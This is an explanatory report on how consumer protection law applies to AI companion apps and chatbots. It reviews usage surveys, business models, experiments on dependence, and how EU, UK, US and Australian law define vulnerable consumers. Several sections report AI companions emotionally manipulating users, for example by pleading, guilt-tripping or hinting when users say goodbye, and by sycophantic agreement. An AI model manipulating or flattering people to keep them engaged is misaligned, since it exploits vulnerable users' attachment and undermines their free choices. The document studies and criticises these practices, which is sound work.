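# Vulnerable-consumer protection law and emotionally engaging AI products

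## What are emotionally engaging AI products, and why might consumer law apply to them?

Consumer protection law limits how businesses may treat the people who buy or use their products. It mostly assumes that buyers can look after themselves well enough if the seller is honest, and it gives extra protection to people who are easier to exploit, such as children, the recently bereaved or people in poor mental health. Emotionally engaging AI products are chatbots, companion apps and AI toys whose conversation invites users to feel cared for or attached. Firms supply them for profit, which is enough for consumer law to apply. It is much less clear whether that law stops a firm from using people's affection for a product to get them to use it longer, spend more or disclose more.

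Attachment to such a product is not harmful in itself. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, note that many users report relief from loneliness and that most documented interactions do no harm. The worry is emotional dependence, in which a user relies on a product for comfort or company, finds it hard to cut back, and is harmed in other parts of life as a result.

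### The products and their users

An AI companion is a product that its maker designs or markets as a friend, partner or confidant. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the US advocacy group Public Citizen, gives examples of this marketing. Replika's website offers "The AI companion who cares", and Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented personalities, used to advertise "AI that feels alive".

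General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini come with no such promise, but people use them for company too. An AI toy is a plush animal or small robot that holds the same kind of conversation, usually with a child, who neither pays for the toy nor reads its terms.

Writers disagree about which AI systems count as companions. A study by a Sciences Po law clinic in Paris and BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, covers only systems marketed for relationship-like interaction. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) classifies systems by what they do, and counts general chatbots as possible companions because they too can engage users emotionally.

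Survey figures support the wider view, since a law that covered only products sold as companions would miss most social and emotional use of chatbots. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, draws on a YouGov survey of about 4,000 American adult internet users in May 2026. Some 27% had used a chatbot in the previous six months for at least one of seven social or emotional purposes. This measure is loose, because one of the seven was plain entertainment, which two thirds of the group selected. A fifth of the group had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of all adult internet users. The survey's tables (Rainie and Husser, 2026) show that 54% of the group use ChatGPT more than any other chatbot, while 1% mainly use Character.AI.

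British figures are higher, though they need some discounting. Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) and found that 20.2% had tried an AI companion. Nearly a third of those had done so only once or twice, and about 1.5% of the whole sample used one daily. Among people who used any chatbot at least weekly, 31% sought personal or emotional support from it at least occasionally. The survey probably overstates national use, because its respondents came from an online panel and 93% had used a chatbot before, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite. A separate survey by the UK government's AI Security Institute found that a third of British adults use AI for emotional support, company or social interaction, with nearly 10% doing so weekly and 4% daily, according to eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for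 Therapy* (2025).

Dedicated companions have fewer users than ChatGPT, but some of those users spend a long time on them each day. ChatGPT's mobile app passed one billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). Claypool cites 20 million monthly users for Character.AI and average daily use as high as 93 minutes, 18 minutes more than TikTok.

### How the products earn money

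*The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) describes an industry that builds its business models around imitating human relationships. The legal scholar Mauricio Figueroa calls this trade "affection as a service". Companies make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases, advertising and data, often in combination.

Companion apps are still a small market. Claypool cites the analytics firm Appfigures, which estimated that at least 337 companion products were earning revenue worldwide and projected that they would take in more than $120 million in 2025. TechSpot reported that in-app purchases across all AI apps exceeded $5 billion that year, including $3.4 billion for ChatGPT. General chatbots account for most of the spending and most of the use, although nobody can say how much of that spending is for companionship.

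Some users spend far more than the average. Figueroa cites press coverage of a man who spent $10,000 in a virtual girlfriend app before his wife found out. Companies also sell emotional connection through general chatbots. xAI offered animated companion characters, one of them sexualised, to subscribers of its chatbot Grok. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying users.

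Claypool argues that firms have a strong incentive to maximise the number of users, the time they spend and the sensitive information they give away. This is plausible for a product funded by advertising or data. It fits a flat subscription less well, because an extra hour of conversation uses computing power without bringing in more revenue. A subscription business gains when customers renew or move to a more expensive plan, so long sessions matter mainly because they can lead customers to do so.

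Advertising raises a separate problem. Figueroa objects to undisclosed promotion in the middle of an affectionate exchange, where the user reasonably takes the conversation to be personal and nothing prompts the caution they would bring to a sales pitch. He concedes that the loss to any one user will probably look trivial, but argues that the losses add up across many users. Users also share private information with AI. In the Elon survey, 39% of the social and emotional users had told AI things that they would not tell other people.

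### The designs at issue

Eight features come up again and again in complaints and proposals:

- Simulated affection: messages in which the character professes love, concern or need.
- Appeals when the user tries to leave: guilt, neediness or a fresh question in reply to a goodbye.
- "I miss you" notifications: unprompted messages, in the character's voice, that call the user back.
- Constant agreement: replies that endorse whatever the user thinks or feels, which researchers call sycophancy.
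- Long-term memory: stored facts about the user that resurface in later conversations.
- Intimacy sold as a paid feature: romance, closeness or shared history available only on a dearer plan.
- Advertising inside the conversation: product suggestions in the same voice as the affection.
- Sudden changes to a character: an update or shutdown that alters or removes it overnight.

Not every product has all of these features. Sciences Po and BEUC, who tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI, treat memory, emotional mirroring, human-like design and constant availability as the common core. They found that only some platforms send unprompted messages, which users can generally control in the settings. Users notice some of the other features themselves. In the Elon survey, 35% said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much, and 27% said it at times seemed to want to keep them talking.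 Sudden change can happen even when a firm is neither malicious nor careless. Figueroa recounts that a popular "boyfriend app" in China closed abruptly in 2023 and left a group of women in distress.

For a lawyer, it matters where a feature came from. Someone at the firm has to write the notification, set the price of the memory plan and sell the advertising space, so these are choices. The origin of simulated affection is harder to determine. Teo and colleagues compare chatbots with social robots, whose makers deliberately give them faces and gestures. A language model learns to continue text from a vast body of human writing, and much of its human-likeness comes from that writing, whether or not anyone planned it. Developers may not be able to control it fully either. Constant agreement can result from training that rewards answers people like. A plea at the end of a conversation could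 come from an instruction to keep the user engaged or from patterns in the way people write to each other.

The distinction between planned and unplanned behaviour is not always clear, because a firm can discover a behaviour it never planned, measure its effect on revenue and choose to leave it in place. The legal weight of the firm's knowledge of the behaviour varies between regimes.

### Three legal tools

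The first tool is the definition of a vulnerable consumer, a person whom the law treats as more exposed than others to harm or undue influence in a market because of personal traits or circumstances. European and British law normally judges a commercial practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably informed, observant and careful. If the law accepts that a practice affects vulnerable people, it judges the practice by its effect on them instead, so a message that most users would ignore may be unlawful because of how it affects someone who is grieving. Legislators wrote these definitions with fairly stable traits in mind, but Teo and colleagues describe vulnerabilities that emerge through interaction with the product, so a user who was not especially vulnerable at first may become so over time.

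An unfair practice test sets the conditions under which a trader's conduct is unlawful even if no specific rule forbids it. Courts can therefore apply it to new products, such as a chatbot that pleads with its users, before legislatures have written rules for them. In Europe and Britain, the practice must be likely to affect a transactional decision, meaning a decision about buying, paying for, keeping or using a product. One recognised form of unfair practice is undue influence, where a trader uses a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed choice. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, and the state attorneys general apply their own tests.

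A duty of care requires a firm to act to prevent foreseeable harm to its customers. An unfair practice test mostly applies to a firm's actions, whereas a duty of care can also apply to its failures to act. For example, if a firm's own records show that a customer's use has more than quadrupled since a bereavement, a duty of care might require the firm to notice and respond. Most consumer law currently imposes no such general duty.

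These tools differ from the two kinds of law behind the best-known cases so far. Someone bringing an injury claim has to show that a person was harmed and connect that harm to the product. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and the parties reported a settlement in principle in January 2026, before the court had ruled on the merits. Consumer law does not usually require an injured person. An authority can act against a practice because of its likely effect on many customers, including those who have lost only money or time.

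Data protection law requires a firm to have a lawful ground for collecting and using personal information. In May 2025 the Italian data protection authority fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million for failings that included weak age checks and not identifying a legal basis for its processing. The law covers whether a companion app may store what a widower says about his wife, but it has much less bearing on whether the firm may charge him more to keep the character talking about her, which is a question of fair dealing.

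Consumer law may still be a poor fit. Sciences Po and BEUC conclude that the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD), the general law on how traders may treat consumers, is based on an outdated view of the market and lacks force in digital settings. The best way to test that conclusion is to apply each regime to the same set of facts.

### An example product

In a hypothetical case, a man whose wife has recently died subscribes to an AI companion. At first he talks to its character for 40 minutes a day, and eventually for three hours. When he tries to log off, the character pleads with him to stay. While he is away, the app sends notifications saying that the character misses him. He has told the character a lot about his late wife, and the app has stored it. The firm then makes that memory available only on a more expensive plan. The firm's own tests have shown that the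 pleading lengthens sessions. The firm says nothing false about the price or about the character being an AI.

All of this is plausible. Figueroa lists mourning and remembrance among the three main uses of artificial companions, and three hours is about twice the average that Claypool cites for Character.AI. A Harvard Business School case study, which Claypool also draws on, reported that Replika's internal research had found its heavy users tended to be struggling with physical or mental health problems. The case study's examples included divorce, terminal illness and job loss.

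The man has no easy grounds for a case. He is an adult, so rules for children do not help him. He has suffered no physical injury, and the firm has not lied to him. Using the product for three hours a day does not prove emotional dependence. That would also require evidence that he finds it hard to cut down and that the rest of his life is suffering. It is also unclear whether someone at the firm wrote the pleading into the character's instructions or the model learned it in training. Either way, the firm has known the pleading's effect since its tests and has kept it.

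## What is the evidence that these designs create dependence, and in whom?

In the example, the firm's tests show that its character's pleading lengthens sessions, and published experiments with similar messages have had the same result. It is harder to determine whether a companion's design causes people to depend on it, and harder still to determine whether they end up worse off.

### Messages at the moment of leaving

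Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which gives the software a chance to respond. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three collections, and in more than half of the most engaged conversations.

The team then audited the six most downloaded companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two team members read the replies and judged that, across five of the apps, 37.4% used emotional manipulation to keep the user talking. The rate was 13.5% on Chai, 26.5% on Character.AI, 31% on Replika, 57% on Talkie and 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs as a wellness product, produced no such replies, so a firm can evidently build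 a companion that doesn't manipulate users into staying.

These totals depend on a broad definition of manipulation. About a third of the manipulative replies only suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a human friend might also do out of politeness. A fifth implied that leaving would hurt the character, and in 13% the character held the user back.

The researchers tested the effect of such replies by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion built for the experiment and then send a farewell. The companion answered either neutrally or with one of five lines from the audit, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these exchanges in an imaginary app and rated their intention to stop using the app.

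| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards (average) | Seconds spent afterwards (average) | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of something left to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

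Every manipulative line kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline increase of up to 14 times is from a very low base, since most people who got a neutral reply sent nothing more. People who got the most effective line stayed an extra 82 seconds on average. "I need you", the line closest to the widower's case, added 26 seconds. That cannot by itself explain his rise from 40 minutes a day to three hours, but his companion can repeat the plea every evening, and he is far more attached to it than a stranger in an experiment would be.

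Curiosity explained much of the effect of the unfinished hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every line. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75% of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely, in some cases reassuring the chatbot.

The needy and coercive lines made people want to quit, but the unfinished hint, by far the most effective, did not. Competition may therefore make these messages subtler without getting rid of them. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

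The experiments were single sessions with paid participants who had no existing bond with the chatbot. They did not include teenagers or measure lasting harm. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the apps' designers planned the messages or even knew about them.

### Dependence over several weeks

Dependence takes time to develop, so trials that last for weeks are a better test of it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an emotionally expressive one, and to a daily topic that was personal, impersonal or open. OpenAI's companion analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*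 (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that they had recruited 2,539 people, so fewer than four in ten finished.

Participants who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. These links were small, and the researchers had not assigned how long each person used it, so people who were already becoming lonelier may have talked to it more.

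The researchers assigned the chatbot's design. People who spoke to the expressive voice became less dependent than people who typed, although the advantages of voice faded with heavier use. An emotional manner therefore does not automatically create dependence.

In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, a newer analysis of the same trial, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that a month of personal conversations reduced participants' preference for discussing personal issues with a human by 10.3% and raised their preference for discussing them with an AI by 11.6%. Impersonal conversations changed little. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, these results are better evidence of cause than the figures on time spent. But they are not quite evidence of dependence, because the preferences came from a questionnaire and the personal-topic group scored lower on emotional dependence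 than people who chose their own topics.

The most direct test of design is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The team adjusted a language model's internal activity to raise or lower its friendliness by fixed amounts. The friendliest version expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and showed interest in the user, while the least friendly was formal and avoided closeness. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

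The warm versions left people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and more interested in future AI companionship, by almost as much. Yet people enjoyed the warm versions less over time, and their lead over the cold ones on how engaging they were fell from 11 points to 4. Psychologists who study addiction call this a separation of "wanting" from "liking", and about 23% of all participants showed it to some degree. One extra person developed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters.

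This pattern is a statistical profile and far from a diagnosis, but it is the best evidence so far that a design choice can cause something like the early stages of dependence. The effect was strongest at a moderate level of warmth, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were fairly close to that level. For some outcomes, the subject of conversation mattered more than the model's manner. Talking about personal matters raised reliance on the AI by 8.6 points, while the warm style raised it by 2.7.

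The trial also gave some versions access to the user's earlier conversations. People noticed the memory, but it made little difference to most outcomes. This weakens the argument that the widower keeps using his companion because of its memory of his wife, although a month of conversations about assigned topics is hardly comparable to a record of someone's marriage.

A smaller trial found no sign that companion chatbots are unusually hard to give up. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Of the 155 who finished, 130 answered a survey four weeks later. Only 22% of the Replika group had kept using the chatbot, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing.

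The two trials are compatible because they made different comparisons. Kirk and colleagues compared a warm AI with a cold one, whereas Guingrich and Graziano compared a companion with popular puzzles. People can grow more attached to a warm chatbot than to a cold one and still prefer a crossword. The Replika users in Guingrich and Graziano's trial had also not chosen the app for themselves, and the researchers had asked them not to share sensitive information with it. The result is good evidence that three weeks with a companion will not make most people dependent, but it is weak evidence about someone who sought one out after a death.

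### Relief, harm and the direction of cause

AI companions relieve loneliness, at least for a while. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* cites earlier work by some of the same researchers, who found that conversations with a companion eased loneliness because users felt heard. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes relief comparable to that from talking with a human stranger, and a gain in well-being over six weeks among students. It also cites a comparison in which a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than a supportive chatbot did, though that matters less to people who have no such peer to talk to.

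Other studies also point to benefits. In the Oxford trial, people felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm version than a cold one, although this difference shrank over the month. After one week and again after two, Replika users in the word-game trial reported a stronger wish for company and support than the control group did. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found that older people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, especially if they had few human ties. The survey was done at only one point in time, so it cannot show that using AI reduced their loneliness.

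*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, another review, finds stronger evidence of benefit for chatbots that deliver structured therapy than for open-ended companions. A company that sells romance or friendship therefore cannot rely on trials of depression treatment alone to show that its product helps users.

The newest long-term study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used Character.AI heavily at the start tended to still use it heavily at the end. Those who were using it heavily at the end spent less time with other people in person and reported lower well-being.

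The effect was tiny. A user whose initial use was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being a year later, through continued heavy use. The researchers measured current chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they could not tell which of the three changed first. Nearly 63% of the original group had dropped out by then, and heavy users were more likely to do so. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully recover the missing answers.

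Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found some evidence both that loneliness leads people to use social chatbots and that using them makes people lonelier. When people used social chatbots more, they later reported more emotional isolation on a single survey question. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. The broader measure deserves more weight, so the evidence that loneliness increases chatbot use looks stronger than the evidence that chatbot use increases loneliness. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory.

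Some users' accounts also suggest that loneliness leads to use. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a qualitative study of companion users, was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". By contrast, in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 regular users and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, while factors including personality and social network size did.

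Randomised trials should show whether these designs cause harm, and so far they have found little on average. Neither the word-game trial nor the Oxford trial found that a companion or a warmer model changed loneliness or social health. In the Oxford trial, people who discussed personal matters for a month had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, so they seem to have missed a small gain rather than suffered a loss.

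These results cover only light use. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the average participant spent about five minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. An ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers assign a grieving person to spend three hours a day with a chatbot character that pressures users to stay. Trials will therefore miss any harm that appears only at that level of use, and studies that follow heavy users will struggle to separate such harm from whatever led those people to use the product heavily.

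### The people most affected

Emotional use of general chatbots is concentrated in a small group. Phang and colleagues used software to label signs of emotion, dependence and affection in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Among roughly 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice feature, most showed any given sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users can therefore look harmless even when a minority has a serious problem.

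Loneliness seems to raise both the possible benefit and the possible risk. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who started out lonelier had more emotional conversations. Those who formed attachments easily, or who tended to avoid their feelings, ended up lonelier. People who had used companion apps before the trial became more dependent on ChatGPT during it. Fang and colleagues present these findings as exploratory because researchers cannot randomly assign personality.

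Yet lonely people may also gain the most. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (2026) cites a large Japanese study that found companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people. The Guangzhou survey suggests how both could be true. Older people who used AI for company were less lonely than others, but among those users, the more dependent were lonelier. On this evidence, a rule that kept lonely people away from companions would probably do harm, and a rule aimed at dependence would be better targeted.

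Guingrich and Graziano tested vulnerability directly by sorting the Replika users into more and less vulnerable groups based on mental health conditions, loneliness, self-esteem, social health and neuroticism. The two groups reported similar effects on their social lives, but with 31 people in one group and 47 in the other, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference.

How much a person confides may also matter. Confiding in other people tends to help, but Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a study of Character.AI users that found the opposite pattern with chatbots. One explanation the researchers offer is that a chatbot cannot share anything personal in return. It is equally possible that people confide more when they are already in trouble.

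There is less evidence about the groups that lawmakers worry about most. The farewell experiments, the Oxford trial, the word-game trial and the Character.AI study all enrolled adults, so their results may not carry over to children. Yet Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. Among the adults in the MIT and OpenAI trial, older participants were slightly more likely to end up dependent, which suggests that the problem is not confined to the young.

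None of these trials set out to recruit bereaved people, so the widower's special risk is inferred from his circumstances: he is probably lonely, has confided a great deal, and uses the app far more than most people do. The evidence about people with mental illness is similarly indirect. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that reports of users in crisis suggest routes to serious harm that a general-population trial would miss.

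### What a regulator could prove

Depending on the law, a regulator may have to show that a design changes behaviour, that the change does harm, that the firm could have foreseen it, and that some identifiable group suffers more than others.

There is strong evidence that emotional appeals affect users' behaviour when they try to leave. The experiments were large and randomised, and the main effect reappeared in a second sample. There is also good evidence that a warm, relationship-seeking style makes people more attached over a month. But the experiments measured time, messages and feelings, not spending. They did not test whether a plea makes someone renew a subscription, whether restricting memories to a more expensive plan makes them upgrade, or what effect "I miss you" notifications have. A regulator who needed proof on those points would do best to demand the company's own test results.

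The evidence is weakest on harm. For most adults at ordinary levels of use, trials have found no average loss of well-being, and long-term studies report small effects of uncertain direction. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* treats dependence and displacement of human contact as documented in some subgroups, but not as a measured effect on the population. A regulator would have an easier task if the law counted lost time or a frustrated choice as harm, because these can be shown without a year of follow-up surveys. For example, most of the people who kept talking after a manipulative farewell had said again that they wanted to go.

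From 2025 at the latest, companies would find it hard to claim that they could not have foreseen a risk of dependence. OpenAI's researchers built classifiers for dependence, linked the results to individual accounts and reported that very heavy users were more likely to show signs of it. According to the Harvard case study, Replika's maker already knew that its heavy users tended to be struggling. The tests in the example prove that the firm foresaw the change in behaviour, but to show that it foresaw harm, a regulator would have to rely on published research or on what the firm could see in its own records.

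Evidence of dependence in specific groups is moderate for groups defined by behaviour and weak for those defined by a trait. In several studies, heavy users and people with a history of companion use show more signs of dependence. Results for lonely people conflict, and those for bereaved people are largely missing. The weak evidence on traits may hinder enforcement less than it seems to, because a company doesn't need to know a customer's personality to see from its logs that he uses the product three hours a day. In this case, the company's records also show that his wife died.

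## Who counts as a vulnerable consumer, and could emotional dependence itself qualify?

Whether the widower in the example is a vulnerable consumer depends on where he lives, because legal systems define the term differently. The label matters in practice because, as *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes, average consumers face a heavier burden of proof than vulnerable ones.

### The European definition

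The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) gives courts three benchmarks. Courts normally use the average consumer. If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, they use the average member of that group. Under Article 5(3), they can also use the average member of an especially vulnerable group, even when the trader addressed everyone.

The average consumer is a legal construct. Under the directive's recitals, the test is "not a statistical test", and judges determine the typical reaction themselves. Ondrejová (2025), in *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC*, explains that the Czech courts treat this as a question of law, so nobody can directly prove how such a consumer would react. The experiments on farewell messages would therefore support a case but not settle it.

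When a firm targets a particular group, a court can judge the firm's conduct by its effect on the average member of that group, even if the group has no particular weakness. If a firm advertises an AI companion to lonely people, for example, the court can consider the effect on the average lonely person. Replika's slogan, "The AI companion who cares", is harder to classify because it appeals to lonely people without naming them.

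Article 5(3) has stricter conditions. The group must be clearly identifiable, its members must be particularly vulnerable to the practice or the product because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader must reasonably be able to foresee the effect on them. Ondrejová points out that the trader need not have intended to exploit anyone, and that a likely effect on economic behaviour is enough without actual harm.

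Article 5(3) also applies only where the practice is likely to distort the behaviour of the vulnerable group alone. In the farewell experiments, ordinary adults stayed longer after a manipulative reply. If such replies affect most people's decisions about the product, a regulator can rely on the average-consumer test and does not need Article 5(3).

Lawyers disagree about whether infirmity, age and credulity are the only grounds for vulnerability. In guidance adopted in December 2021, the European Commission called them "indicative only". *AI and Consumer Protection* (2025) also highlights the Commission's view that vulnerability is dynamic and depends on the situation. Ondrejová argues that the list is closed because the directive fully harmonises national law, so national courts may not add grounds such as unemployment, financial distress or digital vulnerability. The directive's text supports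 both readings, since Article 5(3) lists the grounds without qualification but the recital that explains it introduces them with "such as". The Commission's guidance does not bind courts, so a judge could follow Ondrejová.

Even then, the widower might qualify. Ondrejová reads infirmity broadly enough to include people with addictions and people who have lost someone close. For bereavement, she relies on a 2015 Czech Supreme Administrative Court decision about people arranging a funeral, who often lack information and whose ability to decide is impaired. The precedent is useful but not close, because a man who has subscribed for months has had time to think. Her examples also include foreigners and passengers stranded at an airport, who are not infirm in any ordinary sense, so the closed list may exclude fewer people than it appears to.

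Loneliness alone is a weaker ground for protection. A court could treat depression as a mental infirmity, but most lonely people are not ill. The directive also protects only the "particularly" vulnerable, and Ondrejová takes "particularly" to mean a weakness beyond what any consumer might have.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) is a proposed regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), but it has yet to go through the European Parliament and the Council. Its Article 5(3) would replace "mental or physical infirmity" with "disability" as a ground for vulnerability, keep age and credulity, and add any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, in *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), traces the added words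 to Article 9(c) of the UCPD, which courts use in deciding whether a practice is aggressive.

Article 9(c) covers an individual's misfortune only if the trader is aware of it. The DFA would use similar wording in a test about groups. The Commission states that it is keeping the substance of the existing general clause, so the test will presumably still require an identifiable group and reasonable foresight. A regulator relying on the new Article 5(3) would then not have to prove that anyone at the firm knew about this man's wife.

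Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the wording as recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances and does not depend on categories such as age or disability. They describe this as one of several places where the proposal writes existing interpretation into law. On this reading, bereavement, divorce or job loss could make someone temporarily vulnerable without any diagnosis.

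The wording also sets a high threshold, because a circumstance counts only if it is grave enough to impair judgment. Ordinary loneliness usually is not, since most lonely people can still compare prices and cancel subscriptions. Many also could not name a specific misfortune, although "circumstance" may be broad enough to cover a lasting state. Someone in a short depressive episode is unwell but perhaps not disabled, so replacing "infirmity" with "disability" might even reduce their protection by requiring them to meet the gravity threshold.

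The proposal would therefore establish that circumstances can make a consumer vulnerable, but it would probably leave out people who are merely lonely. The widower has a good case soon after his spouse's death. Two years later, a court might want evidence that grief still impairs his judgment and that he is not simply fond of the character.

### Britain, the United States and Australia

Britain already has a broader rule in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act), which recognises vulnerability that comes from age, physical or mental health, credulity or a person's circumstances. Those circumstances need not be grave, but the trader must be able to foresee the vulnerability.

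The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the Act, interprets credulity broadly. *The DMCC Act and consumer protection* (Driscoll and Roake, 2025) reports that the CMA's guidance covers people "who may more readily believe specific claims", such as environmental claims made to people who worry about the environment. The CMA also suggests that people with eating disorders may be particularly vulnerable to weight-management claims on social media. By the same reasoning, someone who is sensible about everything else they buy could still be vulnerable to an app that says it misses them.

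British financial regulation has a wider definition still. The FCA (2021), or Financial Conduct Authority, treats customers as vulnerable if their personal circumstances leave them "especially susceptible to harm", above all when a firm does not take enough care. Its guidance groups the causes under four drivers:

- Health: conditions or illnesses that affect everyday tasks.
- Life events: bereavement, job loss or the end of a relationship.
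- Resilience: a low ability to withstand financial or emotional shocks.
- Capability: poor knowledge of money matters, low confidence or weak digital skills.

More than one driver of vulnerability can apply to a customer, and customers can move in and out of vulnerability. The guidance covers only financial firms, so it does not apply to companion apps, though it could serve as a model for them.

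US federal consumer law has no general definition of a vulnerable consumer. In its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC said it would judge a practice aimed at a specific audience by its effect on a reasonable member of that audience. It gave the example of a company selling a cure to the terminally ill, who may be more susceptible to exaggerated claims. In its 1980 statement on unfairness, it mentioned firms that exercise undue influence over "highly susceptible classes of purchasers". Neither statement limits the kinds of vulnerability that can count, so loneliness or grief might qualify. But the 1983 standard depends largely on the audience a firm addresses, so it might not cover an app that advertises to everyone but happens to attract grieving people.

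Australian courts use the idea of "special disadvantage", which is not limited to a fixed list of causes. It comes from equity, the branch of judge-made law that allows courts to undo exploitative bargains. In *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983), an elderly Italian couple with limited English guaranteed the debts of their son's company without understanding the risk. The High Court set the guarantee aside because the couple's situation seriously affected their ability to judge their own interests and the bank had good reason to realise this.

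Disadvantage alone is not enough for a claim, as *ASIC v Kobelt* (2019) illustrates. A storekeeper in remote South Australia sold goods on credit to Aboriginal customers and kept their bank cards and PINs. Many of the customers were poor and had little financial knowledge, but the High Court held by four to three that the storekeeper had not acted unconscionably, partly because they understood the basic arrangement and wanted it. An AI companion company could make the same argument about a widower who understands his subscription and finds the AI character comforting.

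| Law | Source of vulnerability | What the trader must know | Does it cover the widower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCPD, Article 5(3) | Infirmity, age or credulity | Effect on the group was reasonably foreseeable | Probably, if grief counts as infirmity |
| DFA proposal, Article 5(3) | Disability, age, credulity, or a grave misfortune or circumstance | Presumably the same | Probably, while grief impairs his judgment |
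| DMCC Act | Age, health, credulity or circumstances | Vulnerability was reasonably foreseeable | Very likely |
| FCA guidance | Health, life events, resilience or capability | Firms must try to understand their customers' needs | Yes, but only as a customer of a financial firm |
| FTC targeted-audience standard | Any trait shared by the audience | Depends mainly on whom the practice targets | Only if the firm targets bereaved or lonely people |
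| Australian special disadvantage | Anything that seriously affects a person's judgment of their own interests | Actual knowledge, including deliberate ignorance | Possibly, on proof of his condition and the firm's knowledge |

### A status or a condition?

Scholars have long disagreed about whether vulnerability belongs to certain groups or is a condition anyone can experience. The OECD's *Consumer vulnerability in the digital age* (2023) calls the traditional method the "class-based approach", since it treats some groups as inherently vulnerable because of traits such as age or education. This approach gives firms more certainty, because they can find out what the law requires for children more easily than what it requires for people in temporary difficulty.

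The American legal theorist Martha Fineman argues that all people are vulnerable because their bodies can fail and they depend on other people and institutions. She therefore rejects the division between vulnerable groups and everyone else. Florencia Luna, who works on research ethics, describes vulnerability as a "layer" rather than a "label". A person may have several layers, and a change in their situation can add or remove one. A widower, for example, gained at least one layer when his wife died.

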